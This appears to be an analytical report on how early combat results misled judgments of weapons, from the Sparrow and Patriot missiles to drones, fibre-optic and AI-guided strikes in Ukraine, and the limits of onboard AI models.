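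Engineers had replaced the Sparrow's vacuum tubes with far more reliable solid-state electronics and improved its motor, seeker and low-altitude performance. The fighting had also changed. Airborne radar aircraft had usually found and identified the Iraqi aircraft before the fighters detected them, and only 15% of engagements involved significant manoeuvring. Both services had also adopted realistic training, including the Air Force's Red Flag exercises, which began in the mid-1970s. The rise from 8% to 51% therefore reflects all of these changes, and the missile's share of it is unknown.

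New Sparrows in Ault's data succeeded in 57% of tests, although the combat record alone made the missile look close to worthless in 1968. The test rate was not far from the 1991 combat rate, but this is partly luck, since the tests were easier than combat and the later missile was much improved. Even so, the gap between 57% and 13% showed in 1968 that much of the failure came from upkeep, handling and crew errors, which the services could correct.

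The Sparrow's problems took a long time to fix. The improved "dogfight" version of 1968 scored only 34 kills from 281 launches, or 12%, over the rest of the war. The services later began work on an entirely new missile, the AMRAAM, to overcome the Sparrow's shortcomings (Duddy, 2025, *FLASHBACK*).

Guns also remained useful for longer than Momyer had expected. Stillion's database of air combat worldwide records more than 200 gun victories in the 1970s but only 26 in the 1980s. Momyer was right that guns would become less important, but the crews who flew over North Vietnam in the 1960s still needed them.

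## When has early success led armies astray?

Guided anti-tank missiles had early success in October 1973, unlike the guided missiles American crews had used in air battles over North Vietnam until that January. On 6 October Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of anti-tank weapons, including the Sagger, a Soviet missile that its operator steered through a wire, and the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket. Within 36 hours about half of Israel's 293 tanks in the Sinai were out of action. Some observers declared the tank obsolete, as others have since 2020 because of drones.

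### What destroyed the tanks of 1973

When analysts later studied the wrecks, they found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war and 90% of the Arab ones, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975). Guided missiles therefore accounted for at most a quarter of the Israeli losses, and probably less, because that quarter also includes any losses to rockets, artillery, mines and aircraft.

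The missiles owed much of their early success to Israeli tactics, which came from an earlier victory. In the Six-Day War of 1967 Israeli tanks had driven round fixed Egyptian positions, and the army overreacted to that success by concluding that tanks could fight infantry without support. Many Israelis also came to believe Israeli propaganda that Arab soldiers would run. The army neglected the arms that protect tanks, going short of artillery and spotters and training its mechanised infantry for a repeat of 1967. When war came in 1973, two divisions reached the canal without their artillery, and commanders sent tanks alone to rescue the garrisons there. On 8 October an Egyptian ambush destroyed or damaged nearly every tank in one battalion.

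The Israelis countered the Sagger by changing tactics, without needing a new weapon. Crews assigned one tank in each formation to watch for missile launches and warn the others to take cover. Because a soldier had to guide the Sagger all the way to its target, firing at the launch point could distract him and send the missile astray. Israeli tanks also began to wait for Arab armour and open fire at extreme range, where their guns and gunners were better. Tanks and infantry got the best results when they protected each other. By the CIA's account, the new tactics had made the threat manageable within four or five days of the war's start. When the Egyptians attacked out of their bridgeheads on 14 October, they reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day.

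The 75% figure covers the whole war and both fronts, including the tank battles on the Golan Heights, so missiles probably caused a larger share of the losses in the Sinai during the first three days. The CIA also warned that its information was flawed. The missiles stopped the Israelis from charging with tanks alone, which a count of wrecks doesn't show. The CIA made a similar argument about Arab air defences, which shot down Israeli aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967 but kept the air force from circling over the battlefield to support the troops. By the same reasoning, the Sagger mattered more than its share of the wrecks suggests.

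The US Army followed General Starry's advice and kept investing in tanks, although it also put anti-tank missiles on its new infantry vehicle, the Bradley. This was a sensible response to anti-tank missiles, which were dangerous but had known counters.

### The Patriot's shrinking score

The Patriot was an immature weapon when it went to the Gulf. The US Army had built it to shoot down aircraft and was still adapting it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Davis (1992) reported that the Army had only three of the improved PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq's extended-range Scuds were also more than a fifth faster than the Soviet missiles the designers had planned for. Engineers changed the software in less than a week, and factories delivered hundreds of missiles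 before the first Scud attacks in January 1991.

The Patriot then appeared to succeed on live television. TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports the claims about it by General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, and President George H. W. Bush. Hildreth's 1992 study for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* document how the official success figures later fell.

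| When | Source of the figure | Patriot's success against the Scuds it engaged |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | Schwarzkopf | 33 out of 33 |
| Near the war's end | Bush | 41 out of 42 |
| After the war | Officials' testimony to Congress | 96% |
| December 1991 | US Army | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel; high confidence of a destroyed warhead in 25% |
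| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9%, weaker evidence in another 16% |

These figures use different definitions of success. In early 1992 the Army counted an interception as a success if the Patriot destroyed the Scud's warhead, disabled it or pushed it away from the defended area. GAO looked only at destroyed or disabled warheads. Part of the fall therefore reflects a stricter definition, but the wartime claims were also about destroyed missiles.

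The errors in the first reports were mostly honest mistakes. A Patriot explodes near its target, so spectators saw a flash whether or not it had done any damage. The system's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile detonated near the point where the target should have been. According to the House committee, the computer would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely one. The Iraqi Scuds also broke up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets.

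The Army's later analysis also had weaknesses. It usually treated a lack of reported damage on the ground as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Davis found that one engineer conducted the main survey of damage in Saudi Arabia. The engineer spent 24 days there and reached the sites days or weeks after the attacks, when workers had often filled the craters. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. Another key source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed. In several cases, its supporting notes credited Patriot crews with destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

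Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged provided a rough control group. They also broke up, and their warheads failed to explode or burned only partly. If a Patriot had been fired at them, the Army would have cited this as evidence of success. This undermines the argument that light damage proved the defence had worked.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could know the Patriot's success rate against Scuds, because the Army had not collected the data. The Patriot may therefore have hit Scuds for which there was no strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought television footage showed that nearly all the Patriots had missed, mostly by hundreds of metres. His critics replied that a Scud could travel 35 metres between two frames of video, which made hits look like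 misses. That gap is too small to explain misses of hundreds of metres, but experts whom GAO (1992) consulted also thought the footage too poor to count hits and misses. An Israeli defence analyst told the House committee that his country's officers credited the Patriot with one warhead and perhaps partial damage to two more. The true rate is unknown but was probably far below the wartime claims.

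An inflated success rate can do harm in the next war. A commander who believed the 96% figure would expect 4% of engaged warheads to get through, but 75% would if the real rate was 25%. Believing that the system worked could also keep people from noticing particular faults. At Dhahran, a software error made one battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had been running for more than 100 hours when its radar searched the wrong area for an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy.

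Hildreth reports that the Patriot's reputation helped justify requests for money to improve it, more funding for the Strategic Defense Initiative and plans for a limited missile defence of the United States. Some of that spending may have been wise anyway, since a defence that misses most of its targets needs improvement. But legislators who thought the Patriot nearly perfect were judging the wider programmes on false evidence.

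### How the Army traded armour for information

Other advanced weapons in the Gulf War also performed worse than first reported. According to TIME, internal Pentagon reports lowered estimates of the F-117 stealth aircraft's success rate from 90% to 60% and the Tomahawk cruise missile's from 85% to about half. Even so, the air campaign was the most accurate in history. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made many claims that were overstated or that they could not support, and that the war's unusual conditions limited what could be learned from it.

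Despite these corrections, American officers in the 1990s wrote of a "revolution in military affairs" in which sensors, computers and guided weapons would let forces find an enemy first and strike from a distance. The US Army built its Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme around this idea. It planned whole brigades of new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, linked by one wireless network, at a cost of about $200 billion.

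RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned history, also traces the programme to two embarrassments. In 1990 the Army could rush only lightly armoured troops to the Gulf and then needed six months to build up its forces. In 1999 it took two months to assemble a force for the Kosovo war, and the 78-day air campaign ended without an Army unit in combat. That October, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, promised to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The Army feared becoming irrelevant and so wanted a light force, which the success of precision weapons made look possible.

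Fast deployment required light vehicles. The Army limited each one to about 20 tons so that it would fit in a C-130 transport aircraft, which ruled out heavy armour. Better information was supposed to make up for this, since a crew that saw the enemy first could shoot before it came under fire.

The Army tested these concepts in wargames set around 2015 to 2025. The games included large aircraft that could take off vertically and carry armoured vehicles into battle, but no such aircraft existed. The Army eventually needed one that could lift about 30 tons vertically, while the Marine Corps' V-22 Osprey could lift 5. The games were supposed to identify problems, but RAND found that the Army came to treat them as proof that the concepts worked. The two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and instant intelligence for units in combat, had the weakest technical support.

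FCS entered full development in 2003. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reports that General Peter Schoomaker, the next chief of staff, later admitted it had only a 28% chance of success. The software estimate grew from 33.7 million lines of code to 114 million. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed that the Army could not obtain intelligence good enough to replace physical protection for its troops. Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that the planned vehicles ignored this experience, and he ended the programme in June 2009. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) puts the cost of the cancellation at tens of billions of dollars.

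### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Scholars have mostly studied military innovations that worked. In *Dangerous Changes*, Kuo (2022) argues that innovation is most likely to weaken a military when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders then look for a new way of fighting that promises to do more with less, and they pay for it by cutting existing forces before they have good evidence that the replacement works. In war, the new force proves too specialised to do the job alone, the enemy exploits the missing capabilities, and units have to relearn the old methods under fire.

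An invented example shows why a shortage encourages gambling. An army has ten brigades, each worth 10 points of strength, but its commitments require 130 points. A brigade that converts to a new weapon is worth 16 if the weapon works and 4 if it fails, and the chance that it works is 30%. If the army converts five brigades, its strength will be:

- 5 × 10 + 5 × 16 = 130 if the weapon works
- 5 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 70 if it fails

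The expected strength is 0.3 × 130 + 0.7 × 70 = 88, less than the 100 points the army started with. An army that needed only 100 points to meet its commitments would have no reason to convert any brigade. The overstretched army may convert five, because otherwise it has no chance of meeting its commitments.

Kuo's main case is armoured warfare between the world wars. The German army mechanised the combined-arms tactics it had developed by 1918. The British army formed armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from other arms. These brigades performed poorly against the Germans in the North African desert in 1941–42. Their failure is also consistent with the War Office's misreading of the evidence from Spain.

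*Military Magic*, Kuo's dissertation, adds two American comparisons. One compares how the Navy and the Air Force prepared for strategic air warfare after 1945 and how each then performed in Korea. The other compares the "pentomic" division of the 1950s, which the Army designed for nuclear battle, with its successor. Plummer describes the pentomic design as five battle groups that were too small to keep fighting for long, and says the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions.

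The theory covers only major changes that a service makes in peacetime, because combat gives armies feedback that they otherwise lack. It therefore applies better to states watching the war in Ukraine than to Ukraine itself. Comparing two armies also cannot separate the effect of tight budgets from the effects of differences in doctrine, commanders and equipment. Germany is an awkward contrast, because the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. Its resources grew quickly only after 1933, so the theory depends on showing that the important choices came later. Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) reports that Kuo was still turning his research into a book.

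The theory also does not explain every case of misleading success. Israel's neglect of infantry and artillery before 1973 seems to have come mainly from overconfidence. FCS fits better, since the Army of the 1990s was taking on new missions after the Cold War with ambitions beyond its means. But the Army never fielded the new brigades, and it still had its heavy tanks when it fought in Iraq. It lost money and time on FCS, whereas British troops in the desert fought with the force the earlier choices had given them.

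### Reasonable bets and the cost of waiting

Some of these decisions look better when judged on what people knew at the time. Sending the Patriot to the Gulf was worth the risk, even with hurried software, because cities and bases otherwise had no defence against Scuds. Officials erred in how they then reported the results.

RAND partly defends FCS, calling the ideas behind it "difficult to dispute" when the Army adopted them. Much of the Pentagon shared them, and a faster Army would have been useful. But experts had warned against setting the weight limit so close to the most a C-130 could carry, and the Army did too little technical analysis before it committed itself. A 28% chance of success can justify a large research programme if the potential benefit is large enough, but it is a poor basis for developing 18 systems and a network at once.

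Overstretched armies also have a fair objection to Kuo's argument against gambling. If the army in the invented example would lose the war with any strength below 130, converting five brigades is the right choice, even though it lowers expected strength. Kuo's argument is much stronger where a government could reduce its commitments instead. Kuo accepts that a service that invests too little in a new capability gives up possible gains.

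Israel's navy benefited from reacting quickly to an enemy's early success. In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Elath*. According to the CIA, Israel quickly decided that a ship of that size had no chance against such boats and sped up its purchase of small, fast missile boats. The Israeli missile had at most half the range of the Egyptian one, so crews developed tactics for getting close. The navy performed excellently in 1973.

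Israel reacted strongly to a single event, but its case differed from the British and pentomic cases in two ways. It had only two destroyers and 11 patrol boats, none with missiles, so it had little existing strength to lose. It also designed its boats and tactics around a known enemy weapon and had six years to work on them. One sinking was enough to prove that a small boat could destroy a much larger ship.

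Waiting is also risky, because rivals do not wait. Overy's *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024) describes catching up with other states' innovations as a central part of military affairs for millennia. In War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald warn that investing in new methods can weaken a military's performance in its current missions and create new vulnerabilities, but they also credit innovation with making the US military the most formidable in the world.

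Plummer, of the policy group ARI, uses the pentomic division, the revolution in military affairs and FCS to argue that the Pentagon usually overcorrects when it reorganises around a promising technology. But a list made up mostly of failures can't show how often that happens. Stephen Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in American military history, found none, and concluded that the mistakes had been failures to innovate. The pentomic division looks like a clear counterexample to Rosen's finding, but neither Plummer's examples nor Rosen's search gives a reliable failure rate.

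Plummer's advice on AI is more persuasive than the history behind it. The Pentagon should use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, but put off reorganising its forces until the systems have passed independent tests under jamming and deception. One reason to wait is a trial in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon undetected. One trial is weak evidence about later systems, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests. The delay could still put the United States at a disadvantage if Horowitz is right that the first state to master a major reorganisation keeps its lead for longer. Plummer partly answers this by recommending field experiments in the meantime, which would let some units start learning before the whole force has to change.

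## How well have drones and AI guidance worked in combat since 2020?

Plummer wanted AI weapons to pass tests under jamming and deception before armies reorganise around them. The wars since 2020 have been a harsh version of that test, but few published results include the number of attempts.

### The rise and decline of the TB2

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan launched an offensive against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and won the war in 44 days. Its best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish propeller-driven drone that drops small guided bombs. Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, and its defence ministry regularly published strike videos. Many commentators concluded that drones had transformed land warfare and made tanks obsolete.

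Azerbaijan's videos from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war showed that drones could find and destroy tanks, artillery and even air-defence launchers, but not how many attacks failed. Armenia relied mostly on Soviet-era air defences designed to stop larger, faster aircraft. Success against such a weak defence should have raised observers' confidence only a little. Azerbaijan also still needed infantry, who took the key town of Shusha on foot two days before the ceasefire.

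The TB2 again did well at first in Ukraine. *Evolution Not Revolution*, a CNAS study (Pettyjohn 2024), credits TB2s with stopping Russian forces on their way to Kyiv in the first days of the invasion. This gives the drones too much credit, because Ukrainian artillery and anti-tank teams were attacking the same columns and many Russian units were short of fuel.

Both sides then strengthened their air defences and jamming, and by 2023 large drones of this type had virtually disappeared from the front, according to Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*. Fried writes that the TB2 had its "moment of glory" early in the war, and that Ukraine now uses it mainly for surveillance over the Black Sea. In Libya, the government's drones failed at first but succeeded after Turkish jammers blinded the enemy's air defences. In both wars, the state of the air defences mattered more than any change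 to the aircraft.

The effectiveness of long-range attack drones has also risen and fallen. The Ukrainian company Fire Point introduced its FP-1 in late 2024 and apparently caught Russian air defences by surprise. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline in the drone's success rate after that, with signs of a recovery by mid-2026.

Fried estimates that defenders stop 70% to 90% of long-range attack drones in flight, but both Russia's Shaheds and Ukraine's drones still do great damage. Ukraine has made up for these losses by launching more drones. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a follow-up to the Australian Army Research Centre's earlier study, reports that Ukrainian launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 in March 2026. Between January and May 2026 these drones hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries. Estimates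 of the country's refining capacity they have put out of action range from about a third to nearly 40%.

### How many FPV drones hit their targets?

Small FPV drones took over attacks on vehicles close to the front. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies were building about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were building 4.5 million FPV drones a year, and Ukrainian forces were using more than 200,000 a month.

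Claims about the effect of drones have grown too. In early 2024 Pettyjohn found that drones mattered most as spotters for artillery, whose firepower even large numbers of small drones could not match. Two years later Molloy attributed about 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones, along with 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both may have been right for their time, because drone use had grown enormously and shell shortages had limited Ukraine's artillery. But an army that uses 200,000 drones a month can cause most of the enemy's losses even if most of them miss.

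The most useful estimates of the hit rate come from Ukrainian operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). They said that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30% to 50%. The operators were estimating from memory, but they had little reason to make their own weapon look bad. Jakub Jajcay, who volunteered for six months on an FPV team in one of the most active sectors of the front, in the Donbas, made a similar judgement in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

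Official totals allow a rough check of the hit rate. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 (DroneXL, 2026). If its forces used 200,000 FPV drones a month, or 2.4 million that year, the strikes equal about 34% of the drones used. The true share for FPV drones alone was probably lower, because the total includes strikes by other types, such as heavy bombers that can fly many missions and drop several bombs on each. Molloy notes that Ukraine's own scoring system ranked one of these bombers, the Vampire, as the most effective strike system of 2025. Some hits go unfilmed, however, which would raise the share. These figures do not settle the hit rate, but they make one well above a third unlikely.

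Hits also don't always destroy the target. The 2025 total includes 29,000 strikes on heavy armour, but several drones often hit the same vehicle. Pettyjohn found that FPV attacks usually disabled large vehicles at best, leaving artillery or aircraft to destroy them.

### What stops the others

CSIS describes four main causes of failure. The first is pilot skill. An FPV drone does not stabilise itself as a consumer drone does, so the pilot has to control its tilt, turn and power by hand, often under fire and in bad weather.

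Moving targets are harder to hit, partly because the video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A truck going 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. The pilot has some time to correct the drone's course when it chases the truck from behind, but almost none when it approaches head-on.

Hills and buildings can also block the radio signal, especially when the drone drops low for its final approach.

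Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so attacking drones often lose their link to the operator just before impact. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming also brings down some Ukrainian drones.

Each side keeps changing frequencies to escape the other's jammers. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, according to Molloy, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover all of that range along the front. The same drone could therefore perform much better or worse with a different radio.

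### Why both armies turned to cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by replacing the radio link with a hair-thin glass cable, which unwinds behind it and carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, first documented a Russian one on 7 March 2024, and Molloy says Ukrainians had copied it within a week. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 but fell behind because 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres.

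The cable lets pilots fly into basements, tunnels and other places where a radio signal would be lost. But the spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to slow down so much that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them with shotguns.

The Russian drones still did serious harm in Kursk. The Atlantic Council reports that over seven months they helped make Ukraine's position unsustainable, and that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia, an unprecedented ratio. Its evidence that Russia concentrated fibre-optic drones in Kursk comes from Russian bloggers' videos, a selective source. The count of lost vehicles is stronger evidence, although other weapons also contributed to those losses.

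Soldiers value these drones because they can reach a target "with near certainty without losing connection" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). Army Technology repeats reports that they miss as much as 80% of the time, which is compatible because a drone can keep its connection and still miss. In this report's earlier invented example, a link that never fails raises the first army's success rate from about 10% to 24%, because drones still break down, search the wrong place or miss. Manufacturing faults are also a problem. One Ukrainian soldier told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit had to make a dangerous journey to exchange faulty drones for working ones.

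Cost may limit the cable's spread. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone costs as little as $350. Both sides buy most of their cable from China. Ukraine has nevertheless increased its supply of fiber-optic drones. Euromaidan Press reports that deliveries reached 92% of the previous year's total in under four months.

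### What AI guidance adds

Terminal guidance offers another way round jamming. In a typical system, the pilot flies the drone until a target appears on the screen and then flips a switch. The software draws a box round the target, tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module, a small camera and computer board, costs about $50 to $100. Learning to use such functions takes half an hour to a day.

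CSIS reported that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20% to 70–80%. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but CSIS did not publish supporting sortie records, and some of the interviewees sell the technology. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the starting rate was about 20%, since an increase from 10% would be seven- or eightfold.

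The figure of 70–80% is more plausible as the share of attacks that succeed once the pilot has locked on to a target than as the share of all drones launched. The software usually takes over after a pilot has found the target, so it cannot help a drone whose motor has failed or whose crew is searching the wrong field. In the invented chain, a system that removed every radio-link failure and never missed would still succeed only 48% of the time. Some systems do help earlier in the flight. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, can hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area.

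"Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is weakest. A good pilot with a working link can aim for that spot. CSIS acknowledges that a guided drone may disable a tank without destroying it.

The module can still be worth buying if it works much less well than claimed. At $100, it raises the price of a $350 drone by 29%, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to just over 19%. If a guided hit did half as much damage as a piloted one, the hit rate would have to reach about 39%. An army could therefore reasonably fit the modules while doubting the published figures.

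Soldiers have been less enthusiastic about AI guidance than its makers. The manufacturer of VGI-9 claims the system can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle and then veered into a pile of debris.

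The armies' choices of drones also suggest that cheap AI modules did not routinely produce a success rate of 70%. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones. The Institute for the Study of War says that both sides had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and chose to expand their use of fibre-optic drones. Both armies would probably have fitted the modules much faster if they had been that reliable, although shortages and the work of adapting each type of drone may explain part of the delay.

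*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian plane made largely of foam and plywood, has basic terminal guidance. The software follows whatever high-contrast moving object the operator has selected, and it cannot tell a tank from a truck. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. These figures show strong demand for the Molniya-2 among Russian forces, but they don't measure how often it hit its target.

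Russia claimed a 77.7% hit rate for its Lancet drone by mid-2024. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) uses this figure to argue that sanctions and shortages pushed Russia towards more effective weapons than Western procurement produces. But Ruzic also notes that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking failure rates, so the figure is weak evidence for that argument. The figure also doesn't separate the AI's contribution from the operator's. Bondar's Ukrainian specialists examined film of a Lancet attacking a fast-moving naval drone and thought a person had probably steered it to the end.

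| Weapon | Reported success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | 10–15%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Operators' estimates to CSIS |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | As low as 20% | Reports repeated by Army Technology |
| FPV drone with AI guidance | 70–80% | Military and industry interviews by CSIS |
| Lancet | 77.7% | Russian claim cited by Ruzic |
| Long-range attack drone | 10–30% get past defences | Interception estimate in Fried |

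These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the weapons. Fried repeats the 70–80% range for AI guidance but adds no sortie counts, so he doesn't independently confirm it. In a convincing test, crews would fly the same drones with and without the module, in the same sector and week, and count every launch.

### Swarms and the V2U

In a true swarm, drones coordinate without a person directing each one. Pettyjohn found that both sides in Ukraine used "stacks" instead, in which several operators combined different drones and talked to each other over ordinary networks. Little had changed by March 2025, when CSIS described Ukrainian swarming as small-scale experiments.

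The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer says it has used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a reported total of more than 100,000 missions. But Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* explains that the software sends several drones to an area, where human pilots take over to attack. Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, said in the same article that swarms were "in the testing phase". The mission count is therefore evidence of experience with coordinated flight, but little evidence about swarms choosing and attacking targets.

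The gap between advertising and combat use has been wider in Russia. The drone maker Kronshtadt began promoting swarms in 2021, including one in which a large drone would command ten smaller ones. Bondar found no confirmed use of these swarms in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen any. Since Russia readily sends unfinished weapons to the front, Bondar takes their absence as a strong sign that they never got beyond the concept stage.

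The V2U, the Russian loitering munition that may be fully autonomous, is a more serious case. Bondar describes groups of six or seven that fly at different heights, possibly recognise one another by wing markings, and scatter when air defences shoot one down. The evidence for autonomy strengthened during 2025. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July had mobile network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment.

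That timeline weakens Bondar's interpretation of a May 2025 attack as a sign that a group of drones made its own decision. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But if they carried modems like the ones recovered soon afterwards, an operator might have redirected them. The later version almost certainly attacks without an operator, but no published hit rate shows how well it distinguishes a military target from a civilian car.

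### American drones that failed and came back

American drones are the clearest recent case of an early verdict being reversed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Californian company Skydio had a military reconnaissance drone, the X2, that communicated on fixed frequencies. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jammers cut the X2's communications and shortened its range, which hurt its reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio told CSIS that its engineers had warned of this weakness.

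The troops were right about the X2, but its main fault was a specification that engineers could change, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that American drones in general did not suit this war. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new drone, the X10D. It can resist jamming and navigate without satellites by comparing images from its cameras, at heights of up to 300 metres, compared with an earlier limit of 30 metres. Skydio also connected the X10D to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map, so other units could use information from its cameras. By early 2025 the company had shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

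Shield AI, another American company, went through a shorter version of the same process with its V-BAT reconnaissance drone. It delivered a few for testing in the summer of 2024 and later flew the aircraft against seven jammers at once on a Ukrainian range. In a combat trial, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT from 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory. It found a Russian Buk air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones when the company could build only 120 a year.

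Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded the third example, the Bumblebee, a drone that uses AI to finish its attacks. Ruzic reports that it had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and thousands more since. Russian engineers who examined captured Bumblebees praised "the highest quality" components and warned that the technology would prove effective. Their private assessment is better evidence than the maker's marketing, but it covers the drone's construction and prospects, not its combat results. A US military task force has since ordered a second version, which can also hunt enemy drones, according to Janes.

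Most of the favourable evidence about Skydio and Shield AI comes from the companies themselves, and none of these programmes has published loss or failure rates. The evidence for a reversal is Ukraine's continued use and orders, which is fairly strong because a country at war has little reason to commit scarce money and pilots to equipment that does not work. Skydio recovered by replacing its drone, whereas the Bumblebee reached the front with its AI already built in, so only Skydio's case shows how far an early failure can mislead observers about a maker's later products.

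### What still limits autonomy

Most of the AI in today's drones is narrow. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or guiding the drone over the last stretch of its flight (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, might let a drone interpret an order, understand an unfamiliar scene and change its plan.

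GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in late 2026, concludes that general-purpose AI models cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models react fast enough but cannot handle many complex decisions. Large ones reason better but are too slow for many flying tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions. A drone could send its pictures to a large model elsewhere, but it would then need a radio link, which can be jammed. Carrying the model on board requires a heavier, costlier chip that uses more power. Onboard hardware also limits narrower software. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

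Two experiments from October 2026 show the trade-off between a model's size and its speed on a drone's own computer. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that interpret images and language in simulated drone flights. Models with 8 and 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, planned continuous routes when they ran on remote servers. On drone-sized computers, they responded so slowly that the drone hovered in place and drifted off course. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) used a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, running entirely on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter followed spoken-style instructions past landmarks in 10 places, including factories, parks and city streets, and the model matched or beat larger general-purpose models in 14 of 15 comparisons. The tests involved no jamming or hiding targets, but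 they show that a small model trained for one job can do things that recently needed a much larger one.

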